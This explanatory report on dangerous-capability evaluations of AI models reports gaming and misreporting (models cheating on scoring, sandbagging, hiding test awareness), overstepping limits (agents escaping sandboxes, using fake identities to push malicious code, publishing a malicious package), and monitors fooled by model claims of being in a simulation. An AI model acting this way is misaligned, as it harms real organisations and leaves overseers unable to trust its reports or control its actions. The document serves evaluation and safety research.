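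Perhaps the most realistic models in Le and colleagues' study had no password and were instead trained by reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. The activation edit recovered 95–101% of the ability when the answer was a single letter. In a version where the model wrote out its answers freely, three of four trained models resisted every edit that left their writing intact. Most dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a network, are more like the second version. Le and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their method works on sandbagging that arises naturally, where a model deliberately performs below its ability without having been built to do so.

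A method that can't unlock a simple password-locked model probably shouldn't reassure anyone about a real model. But success on such an artificial case doesn't show that the method would work against better concealment. There is much stronger evidence that training can remove ordinary refusals, which researchers have repeatedly done with real models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI's study, developers of open-weight models mostly estimated misuse by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with skilled engineers, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They played that role themselves, training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's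 own reinforcement-learning methods.

The experimenters trained one copy of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also covers AI self-improvement, but they left it out because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and would remain so after a little extra training. They trained the biology copy to answer without refusing, use a web browser and do better on a mixture of public and internal biology questions. They trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, giving it a command line and a browser but blocking websites that contained the solutions.

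They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. If the trained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below that level too.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the trained copy beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for this. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in biology, though its lead was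 small on most tests.

Cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which puzzle practice didn't fix. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

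Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, without substantially advancing them. They say their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The study is good evidence that a fairly serious attempt at misuse training would not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3. It doesn't establish an upper limit on how dangerous the model could be made, because the training data were limited, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. The argument also relies on OpenAI's assessment of o3 being correct, and the company was testing a model it wanted to release.

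Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. This made the comparison more cautious. But they acknowledge that comparing each release only with models already available could miss a series of small increases that together reach a dangerous level. They therefore recommend also considering a model's absolute capabilities, and they expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach "High".

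By November 2026, Tse and colleagues were calling worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, broader access through a hosted service followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. The order matters because a company can withdraw a hosted model if somebody finds a more effective way to train it for harm, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

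## Deciding whether a low score means the model cannot do it

A model may still fail after evaluators have chosen sensible tasks, tried several scaffolds, allowed plenty of tokens and perhaps trained it. This doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, because the same score could come from refusals, a broken tool, a test that ended too early, a questionable way of counting cheating, or a model that recognised the test and held back. Evaluators can check some of these explanations by reading the transcripts, but others may leave no trace, so it makes sense to start with the easy ones.

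### Refusals and broken tools

A refusal is usually easy to find because the model writes it out, but partial refusals are harder to spot. A model may give general advice where the task called for exact steps, or do everything except the dangerous part. Evaluators can count the attempts where this happened and repeat those tasks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the score goes up, the first result partly measured the developer's safety training. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies publish results from before and after they add safety measures, since the second set alone can hide what a model can do.

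Broken tools show up in the record as error messages, empty results, cut-off files and correct answers that the scoring program rejects. Finding them can take a lot of reading. METR, for example, classified the mistakes behind 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The pattern of scores can also reveal a fault that nobody noticed in the transcripts. METR's example protocol for testing autonomous abilities sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with tasks at each level taking about four times as long as those at the level below. The protocol adds up the average success rate at each level and converts the total, L, into a time horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. The table compares two of the protocol's invented examples.

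| Time the task takes a person | Ordinary pattern | Suspicious pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Calculated time horizon | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

A model that can sometimes finish a month of work shouldn't fail 40% of half-hour jobs. Perhaps a tool broke on the easy tasks, or the model had memorised answers to the hard ones. METR tells evaluators to assume the 2.8-hour figure is misleading, which implies that they should find out what went wrong before using it.

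### Performance that is still rising

To see whether a test ended too early, evaluators can plot the success rate against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the end, as it often was in AISI's study of computing time, they should raise the token limit and run the test again.

A score that levels off as the token budget grows is only reassuring if the model had a good scaffold. When METR tested a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, it allowed up to 8 million tokens per run and expected that only one model, Qwen2.5-72B, would benefit much from a larger budget. But METR had spent only about one working day on elicitation for each model, and it acknowledged that the models might perform much better with other scaffolds.

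Evaluators can also look at how much the score improves as they do more work. If each day of work on the scaffold produces a large gain, they probably haven't reached the model's limit. METR saw this with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. METR found that o1-preview did not outperform the best public model it had already evaluated, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound" the new model's capabilities. It had seen strong reasoning and planning, and a little work on the scaffold had improved performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended, reportedly after about ten days.

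The score alone would have suggested that o1-preview was nothing new. METR was right not to treat the score as the model's limit, since the rising score and the fixable failures both suggested that the model could do more. In this situation, a developer can give the evaluators more time or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Releasing the model on schedule because nobody has proved it dangerous would defeat the purpose of the test. A new kind of model is likely to need the most time, because evaluators haven't learned how to use it yet, and it is also the most likely to surprise them.

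### The three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a score too high or too low. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating on its software tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to score it. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

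METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), meaning it would succeed half the time on tasks of that length. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). When METR counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours.

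The same runs can produce very different scores depending on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Discarding them also leaves only four attempts to measure. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it lost all its data on several informative long tasks.

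Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, which is a risk when the purpose is to rule out a dangerous one. A model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Counting cheating as success can overestimate the model's ability, because stealing the answer to a 100-hour task may take very little time or skill. Discarding attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. A developer with a danger threshold of 40 hours could have placed GPT-5.6 Sol above or below it, depending on which rule it chose.

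Evaluators can close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so stating the rules more clearly might also help. Until evaluators have runs without cheating, they should report the result under each scoring rule. The cheating itself is also worth examining, because a model that breaks into a scoring system has shown some skill at hacking.

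METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be correct, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. The trend is also weak evidence against the kind of sudden jump that evaluators most want to catch.

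### When a model recognises the test

A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that somebody may be testing it. Evaluators can search for such remarks and compare the attempts that contain them with those that don't. This comparison can mislead, because the prompts that look most like tests may differ in other ways too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had reported that GPT-5's awareness of being tested correlated with its honest behaviour. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, it withdrew the claim that this was clear evidence that the awareness caused the honesty.

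The model's belief about the test's purpose also seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) took the 55 harmful requests that had prompted the most remarks about testing and collected 500 responses to each from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Another model then sorted the remarks about testing. Some treated the request as a test of ability, such as following complicated instructions, and others as a test of whether the model would refuse.

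Qwen3-32B complied with 57.3% of the harmful requests when it wrote that it was facing a capability test, compared with 25.2% when it wrote about a safety test. But it refused least often when it didn't mention testing at all. Its refusal rate was 34.7% in those responses, 42.6% when it mentioned only a capability test and 79.8% when it mentioned only a safety test. So these results don't show that evaluators should tell models they are taking a capability test.

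Zhuang and Aranguri also tried to find out whether the remarks caused the difference. They took reasoning that didn't mention testing, replaced one sentence with a remark about a test, and let the model continue 50 times. They report that 10 of the 11 remarks changed compliance in the direction they had predicted, but they are inconsistent about which direction that was. In the results section, they describe the capability remarks as reducing compliance, while in the discussion they describe them as producing fewer refusals than the safety remarks. The causal claim is hard to rely on until someone resolves this.

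The study measured how willing the model was to comply with harmful requests, mostly for text, not how well it performed. The results therefore bear on hidden refusals in capability tests, and only indirectly on deliberate underperformance. An evaluator who gets a low score should record what kind of test the model thought it was taking. If failures cluster in the attempts where it suspected a safety test, the evaluator should reword the task or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, then run the test again.

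A model's failure to mention being tested is only weak evidence that it is unaware of the test. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol less often mentioned being tested, and cautioned that the model might be less aware of tests or might just be showing its awareness less. Forkast concluded that the model had learned to hide its awareness, citing the fact that it reasoned about grading criteria more often than its predecessor did. That conclusion seems too strong, because although such reasoning is compatible with hidden awareness, a model could also reason about grading criteria on any graded task.

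### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because a model that does it well produces the same record as a weak model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Barnes said that a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before answering could use them to recognise one of METR's tests, work out that OpenAI wouldn't want to see a high score, and decide to do a mediocre job. She didn't think this was very likely, but she worried that evaluators who couldn't see the reasoning would get the same result from a weak model as from a dangerous one underperforming on purpose.

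The clearest sign that a low score is deliberate is a stated plan to underperform, so evaluators should ask for the model's full reasoning rather than a summary. OpenAI gave METR this access for GPT-5.6 Sol. Barnes warned that even full reasoning might not reflect what the model is doing, especially if training rewarded correct answers and punished suspicious-looking thoughts. Such training could teach a model to write innocent-looking text while still doing the forbidden calculation. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the reasoning in this way.

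A model that scores well below chance on multiple-choice questions can probably identify some of the correct answers and is avoiding them. A model that does much worse on dangerous biology than on harmless biology of similar difficulty might be sandbagging, but it might also be refusing or have seen less of the dangerous material in training. Evaluators can next train the model on the task. A large jump in its score after a few examples would suggest a hidden ability. If training changes nothing, sandbagging becomes less likely, but evaluators can't rule it out, because training also failed on some of the hardened models.

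### How many failures are enough

Even when every attempt is a fair one, a capable model can fail by bad luck. The highest success rate p that is still compatible with n independent failures at 95% confidence is the one at which (1 − p)^n, the chance of failing every time, equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, a model that fails ten times in a row could have a true success rate of up to 26%. After 60 straight failures, the limit drops to 4.9%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 failures.

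Whether 4.9% is reassuring depends on how many tries an attacker gets. At that success rate, someone who makes 50 attempts will probably succeed at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 50 attempts is no more than 5%, evaluators would need about 2,900 failures in a row. Few evaluators will run a long hacking task that many times, so they usually need other evidence, such as the model never getting past the first few steps.

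The calculation assumes that p is the same on every try, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the scoring is correct. Sixty tries at one task meet these assumptions better than one try at each of 60 tasks. The result also applies only to the scaffold, prompt and token budget that the evaluators used. If the browser was broken, for example, 60 failures don't show whether the model could do the task with a working one.

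Under METR's protocol, if the 95% confidence interval for a model's overall score includes the danger threshold, the evaluators rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below it. Unless that happens, they treat the model as having crossed the threshold. They also have to correct for stopping as soon as the result looks good, because someone who checks often enough will eventually get a reassuring interval by luck. METR didn't think requiring 99% confidence would help much, since most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place.

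### How much a negative result should change the estimate

The other calculation gives the chance that the model has the ability even though it failed the test. It combines estimates of the prior and the test's sensitivity. The prior is the chance that the model has the ability, judged before the test from evidence such as earlier models. Sensitivity is the chance that the test would detect the ability if the model had it.

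With a prior of 20% and a sensitivity of 60%, 20 of every 100 models would have the dangerous ability, and the test would catch 12 of them and miss 8. The other 80 models would also fail, assuming that a model without the ability never passes. A model that failed would therefore still have about a 9% chance of having the ability (8/88). If the sensitivity were 95%, the test would miss only one model with the ability, and the chance would be about 1% (1/81).

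A developer who treats a negative result as proof of safety in effect assumes that the test's sensitivity is nearly 100%. The prior also matters. If the last model came close to the threshold, the prior for the next one might be 50%, and a negative result from the test with 60% sensitivity would leave a 29% chance that the new model has the ability.

Repeating a test adds little evidence if both runs are likely to miss the ability for the same reason. If two tests each had a 60% chance of catching the ability and missed it for unrelated reasons, two negative results would cut the chance that the model has it from the 20% prior to about 4%. But if both missed it because they used the same bad scaffold, the second result would add nothing, and the chance would stay at the 9% left after the first. Evaluators therefore gain more from a second team with different methods than from another hundred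 runs of the first test.

Sandbagging also limits what a better test can achieve. Suppose one in ten of the dangerous models would hide the ability successfully, while the test catches 95% of the rest. Of 20 dangerous models, it would miss two that were hiding the ability and about one (0.9) that wasn't. A model that tested negative would then still have about a 3.5% chance of being dangerous. Most of that chance would come from sandbagging, and better tools and more tries would barely reduce that part.

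This calculation depends on the sensitivity of a real dangerous-capability test, which nobody knows. Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities give only a rough estimate of it. The numbers above are therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating the risk from a particular model.

### Allowing for later improvement

A correct result can also go out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. METR's protocol therefore raises the measured score to allow for plausible future improvement, then compares the adjusted score with the danger threshold. For example, if the threshold is a 50% success rate, a model that scores 30% stays below it with an allowance of 8 percentage points but exceeds it with an allowance of 26.

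In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to estimate the size of such gains. They reviewed published results on techniques such as teaching a model to use a browser or having a second model choose among many answers. To compare the techniques, they calculated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

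Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training they required usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues concluded that evaluators should treat a measured ability as a lower bound, and that developers could add a safety buffer by triggering precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 rules, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and met the evaluation threshold if it passed half the tasks.

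Davidson and colleagues could only roughly estimate how much each technique improves performance, because they ran no experiments of their own and researchers who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does best. Many of the gains are also narrow; a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, so multiplying the gains together would probably overstate the total.

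METR (2024) measured how much GPT-4 could be improved on 195 tasks, which mostly involved programming, research questions and estimation. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

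METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, it isn't easy to make it dramatically more capable. If so, the large allowance that a raw model needs can be reduced for a well-trained one. But METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Its tasks also weren't especially dangerous, and developers might have left more room for improvement on tasks that were. Later that year, a little work on the scaffold also improved o1-preview substantially, so an 8-point allowance taken from GPT-4 would have been a poor guide to this new kind of model.

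More recent evidence points to larger gains, at least in cybersecurity, where a bigger token budget alone raised AISI's time-horizon estimate about sevenfold. This result covers only one kind of improvement in one field, so it can't serve as a general margin, but it does make a small fixed margin harder to defend.

METR's protocol sets a very low threshold so that it doesn't have to estimate the gain precisely. If a model's time horizon is below one hour, METR thinks even training a successor with four times the effective computing power is unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from autonomous AI. Models have since exceeded that threshold. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it calculated that figure differently.

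For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on its earlier, broader conclusion that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models replicating outside human control. It judged that the new model was an incremental improvement of this kind, with no critical changes in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. This approach takes less work than repeating the whole argument for each release, but it fails if a change that looks incremental matters more than expected.

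Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes that developers forecast improvements in elicitation and then monitor whether they occur. A developer can do this by continuing to test the same system with the latest elicitation methods. Monitoring is less useful for an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw it, so the developer needs to make a larger allowance for future improvements before release.

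### Whether company reports justify their conclusions

All these checks are more useful to the public if companies explain how they performed them. Critics said the leading companies' 2025 reports left out details. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain what score would have led it to conclude that o3 could give novices that help.

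The other companies' reports had similar gaps. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests to support its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities, but didn't compare the model's scores with human scores. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, but didn't make clear which results it had based those judgments on.

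Critics also argued that the companies hadn't tried hard enough to get high scores. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable, but didn't explain why. Google DeepMind raised one of its results from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. A developer can get a low score without cheating. METR notes in its protocol that a model nobody has prepared for long autonomous tasks will do badly on them by default.

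Current tests may overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real projects require it to remember and learn over much longer periods. This could justify setting a threshold above expert scores on short questions, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cleared one model and not another. A company that relies on this argument should make it in its report. Barnes, discussing OpenAI's report on o1, said that she didn't want to penalise a company for being more open, and blamed the general state of evaluation more than the team that did the work. That is fair to the evaluators, but readers still need to see the reasoning behind a conclusion to check it.

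Government evaluators claimed less for their results. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their joint test of o1 a preliminary and partial assessment of the model's capabilities at one point in time, and said that judging the risk would also require other information.

METR's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol meets several of the critics' demands. It gives the result under each scoring rule, rejects all three results as measurements, and names the other evidence behind its conclusion. But METR is an outside evaluator, so its report isn't evidence that the companies' own system cards have improved. METR also relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared privately, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

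## When a directed test shows behaviour nobody asked for

When METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks, the model cheated by extracting hidden source code, which METR had not asked it to do. The cheating made the model's capabilities hard to measure, but it was also evidence of what the model would choose to do. Evaluators usually set a goal and leave most of the method to the model. A capability test can therefore also produce evidence about propensity, especially about how a model behaves once the obvious methods have failed.

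Models fairly often do things nobody asked for in directed tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least sometimes. AISI counted an action as cheating if it served the task's goal but was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

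### Recording what the model added

To use such behaviour as evidence, evaluators need to separate what the instructions required, what they permitted and what the model added. The table does this for GPT-4's encounter with the TaskRabbit worker and for a set of AISI tests in July 2026. The information on the AISI tests comes from AISI's *Incident Report* and OpenAI's (2026) description of the instructions.

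| | GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker | AISI's network tests |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Hire someone to open an account with a puzzle-solving service | Break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of text |
| Permitted | Use a false name, an email account and a debit card | Attack the listed networks and download tools from the internet |
| Added | A lie about a vision impairment | Fake identities, attempts to deceive real people, and an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project |

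The middle row is the hardest to fill in, because instructions leave a lot unsaid. AISI's prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI wrote that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The record should therefore show whether an added action broke a stated rule, which is a failure to follow instructions, or only an unstated one, which is more like bad judgement.

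The top row can also be misleading. If a task has no permitted solution, a model can only give up or do something it shouldn't. In several of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. But in some runs, agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI ran these tests 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a project's maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found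 no evidence of real-world harm.

The tests show that such behaviour is possible, but nine runs out of 43, or about 21%, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public view.

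### Hugging Face and Anthropic's review

A week before AISI discovered its incident, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after this disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all.

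A configuration mistake in an environment built by Irregular gave Claude internet access, so unlike OpenAI's models, it didn't have to break out. Its prompts told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and they set no limits on where to look for the hidden text. In a similar incident in Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target.

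Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate probably understates how readily the models attack real systems when they have the chance, because most runs probably didn't have both an unreachable target and a real system that looked like part of the exercise.

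The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but it published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model attacked a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

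In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that the systems were simulated. In September, it revised this judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

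The change was based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only 1% of its steps, but separate copies of the model, shown each result by itself, judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. When Anthropic added stronger signs of reality just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it continued in roughly 45% of reruns with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those reruns.

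A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

These comparisons are much better evidence about propensity than the incidents by themselves. They suggest that Mythos 5 mostly disregarded evidence about where it was, while Opus 4.7 failed to check whether it had permission. However, each rerun began with the model already well into an attack, so some of the behaviour may have been a continuation of what came before.

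### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI then tested for this behaviour without exposing real people to it, by having a separate AI model simulate every tool and website. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) told models to solve a hard cybersecurity challenge and recorded whether they attacked outside software projects instead. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by corrupting software that the target installs.

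The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The instructions listed the parts of the network in scope, which didn't include the public internet, and the summaries didn't suggest a supply-chain attack. As in July, AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers.

GPT-5.5 never attacked an out-of-scope project, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 figure comes from fewer scenarios. A run counted only if the model tried to deliver malicious code, and many runs ended before that point because the model got stuck, often while trying to set up a fake identity.

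The percentages therefore reflect both ability and willingness. A model as willing as Astra but worse at the intermediate steps would have scored lower. Souly and colleagues found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often in general, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but 29% against 6% doesn't mean Astra was nearly five times as willing.

The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs of those scenarios. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. So most of the attacks depended on a gap in the instructions that one sentence could close, but a few did not.

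In the same scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after writing that the reply was probably automated. This makes the "permitted" row harder to fill in, because a model could reasonably read such a reply as leaving the decision to it. Evaluators would learn more from a reply that clearly refused. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked, so asking for permission more often doesn't necessarily mean that a model attacks less.

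Astra might also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation, and it sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. It once called a 64-character code suspicious for having only 63 characters.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI said Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures for going beyond the authorised target as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Both rankings could be correct for the situations tested, but neither shows which model is better behaved in general.

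### What the tests imply about ordinary use

Classifiers run outside the model, so switching them off probably changes what gets blocked more than what the model tries to do. Anthropic's models also kept their safety training during the July incidents. The tests are therefore fairly good evidence of what the models will try, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the versions people can buy would cause.

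Anthropic ran the classifiers from its released models on three of its incidents. They triggered near the start of every transcript, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so the early triggering is less reassuring about a model that strays during an ordinary software job. However, the classifiers also flagged more than 40% of turns when Anthropic gave them only the model's actions. Another monitor, designed to catch sabotage, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

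The instructions are a bigger obstacle to generalising. The models were told to attack something, and at least one of AISI's simulated prompts also said not to give up if the first approach failed. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But when it simulated programming and data jobs that a model couldn't finish inside its sandbox (the sealed environment it runs in), Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Models can evidently do this without being told to attack anything, and for some a blocked task may be enough.

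All of these rates were measured in difficult situations that somebody constructed. To estimate harm in ordinary use, a developer also has to know how often such situations arise. If one job in 10,000 put a model in Astra's position and it attacked 29% of the time, a million jobs would produce about 29 attacks. If such situations were a hundred times rarer, three million jobs would produce about one. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how often they arise. In its simulation of the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, but the AI model running the simulation was trying to provoke such actions.

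### Keeping the test from causing harm

Evaluators can create some of the danger they are trying to measure. In 2023, Barnes was worried about training models to do harmful tasks for a test. If the training succeeds, the evaluator has a copy that is better at the task and that someone could steal. The training may also make the copy more inclined to do harm.

There is now some evidence for the last of these. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a Claude model on 80 environments in which a model could score well by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. In a simplified version of the July incident, it also attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models Anthropic tested did. Evaluators who use reinforcement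 learning to draw out an ability also reward success, so badly designed tasks could leave them with a more reckless model than the one they set out to test.

An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by training the model on harmless stand-in tasks that require similar skills, such as questions about fictional machines or safe biology. These tests are less sensitive, however. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject may not recover an ability that a model hides only on another. If the evaluator must train on the harmful task, the trained copy needs at least as much protection as the original, and there is a good case for deleting it afterwards.

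Isolation has become more important as evaluators have stopped supervising each step. In the 2023 test of GPT-4, a researcher carried out the model's web actions by hand and could refuse any of them. AISI's agents worked alone. Their unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed unusual data leaving the system three days later. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour.

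AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Mathur reported that AISI ran its Zero Energy range with the internet off, so the set-up error in that test exposed only simulated machines. Configuration mistakes will presumably keep happening, so a second barrier is worth having.

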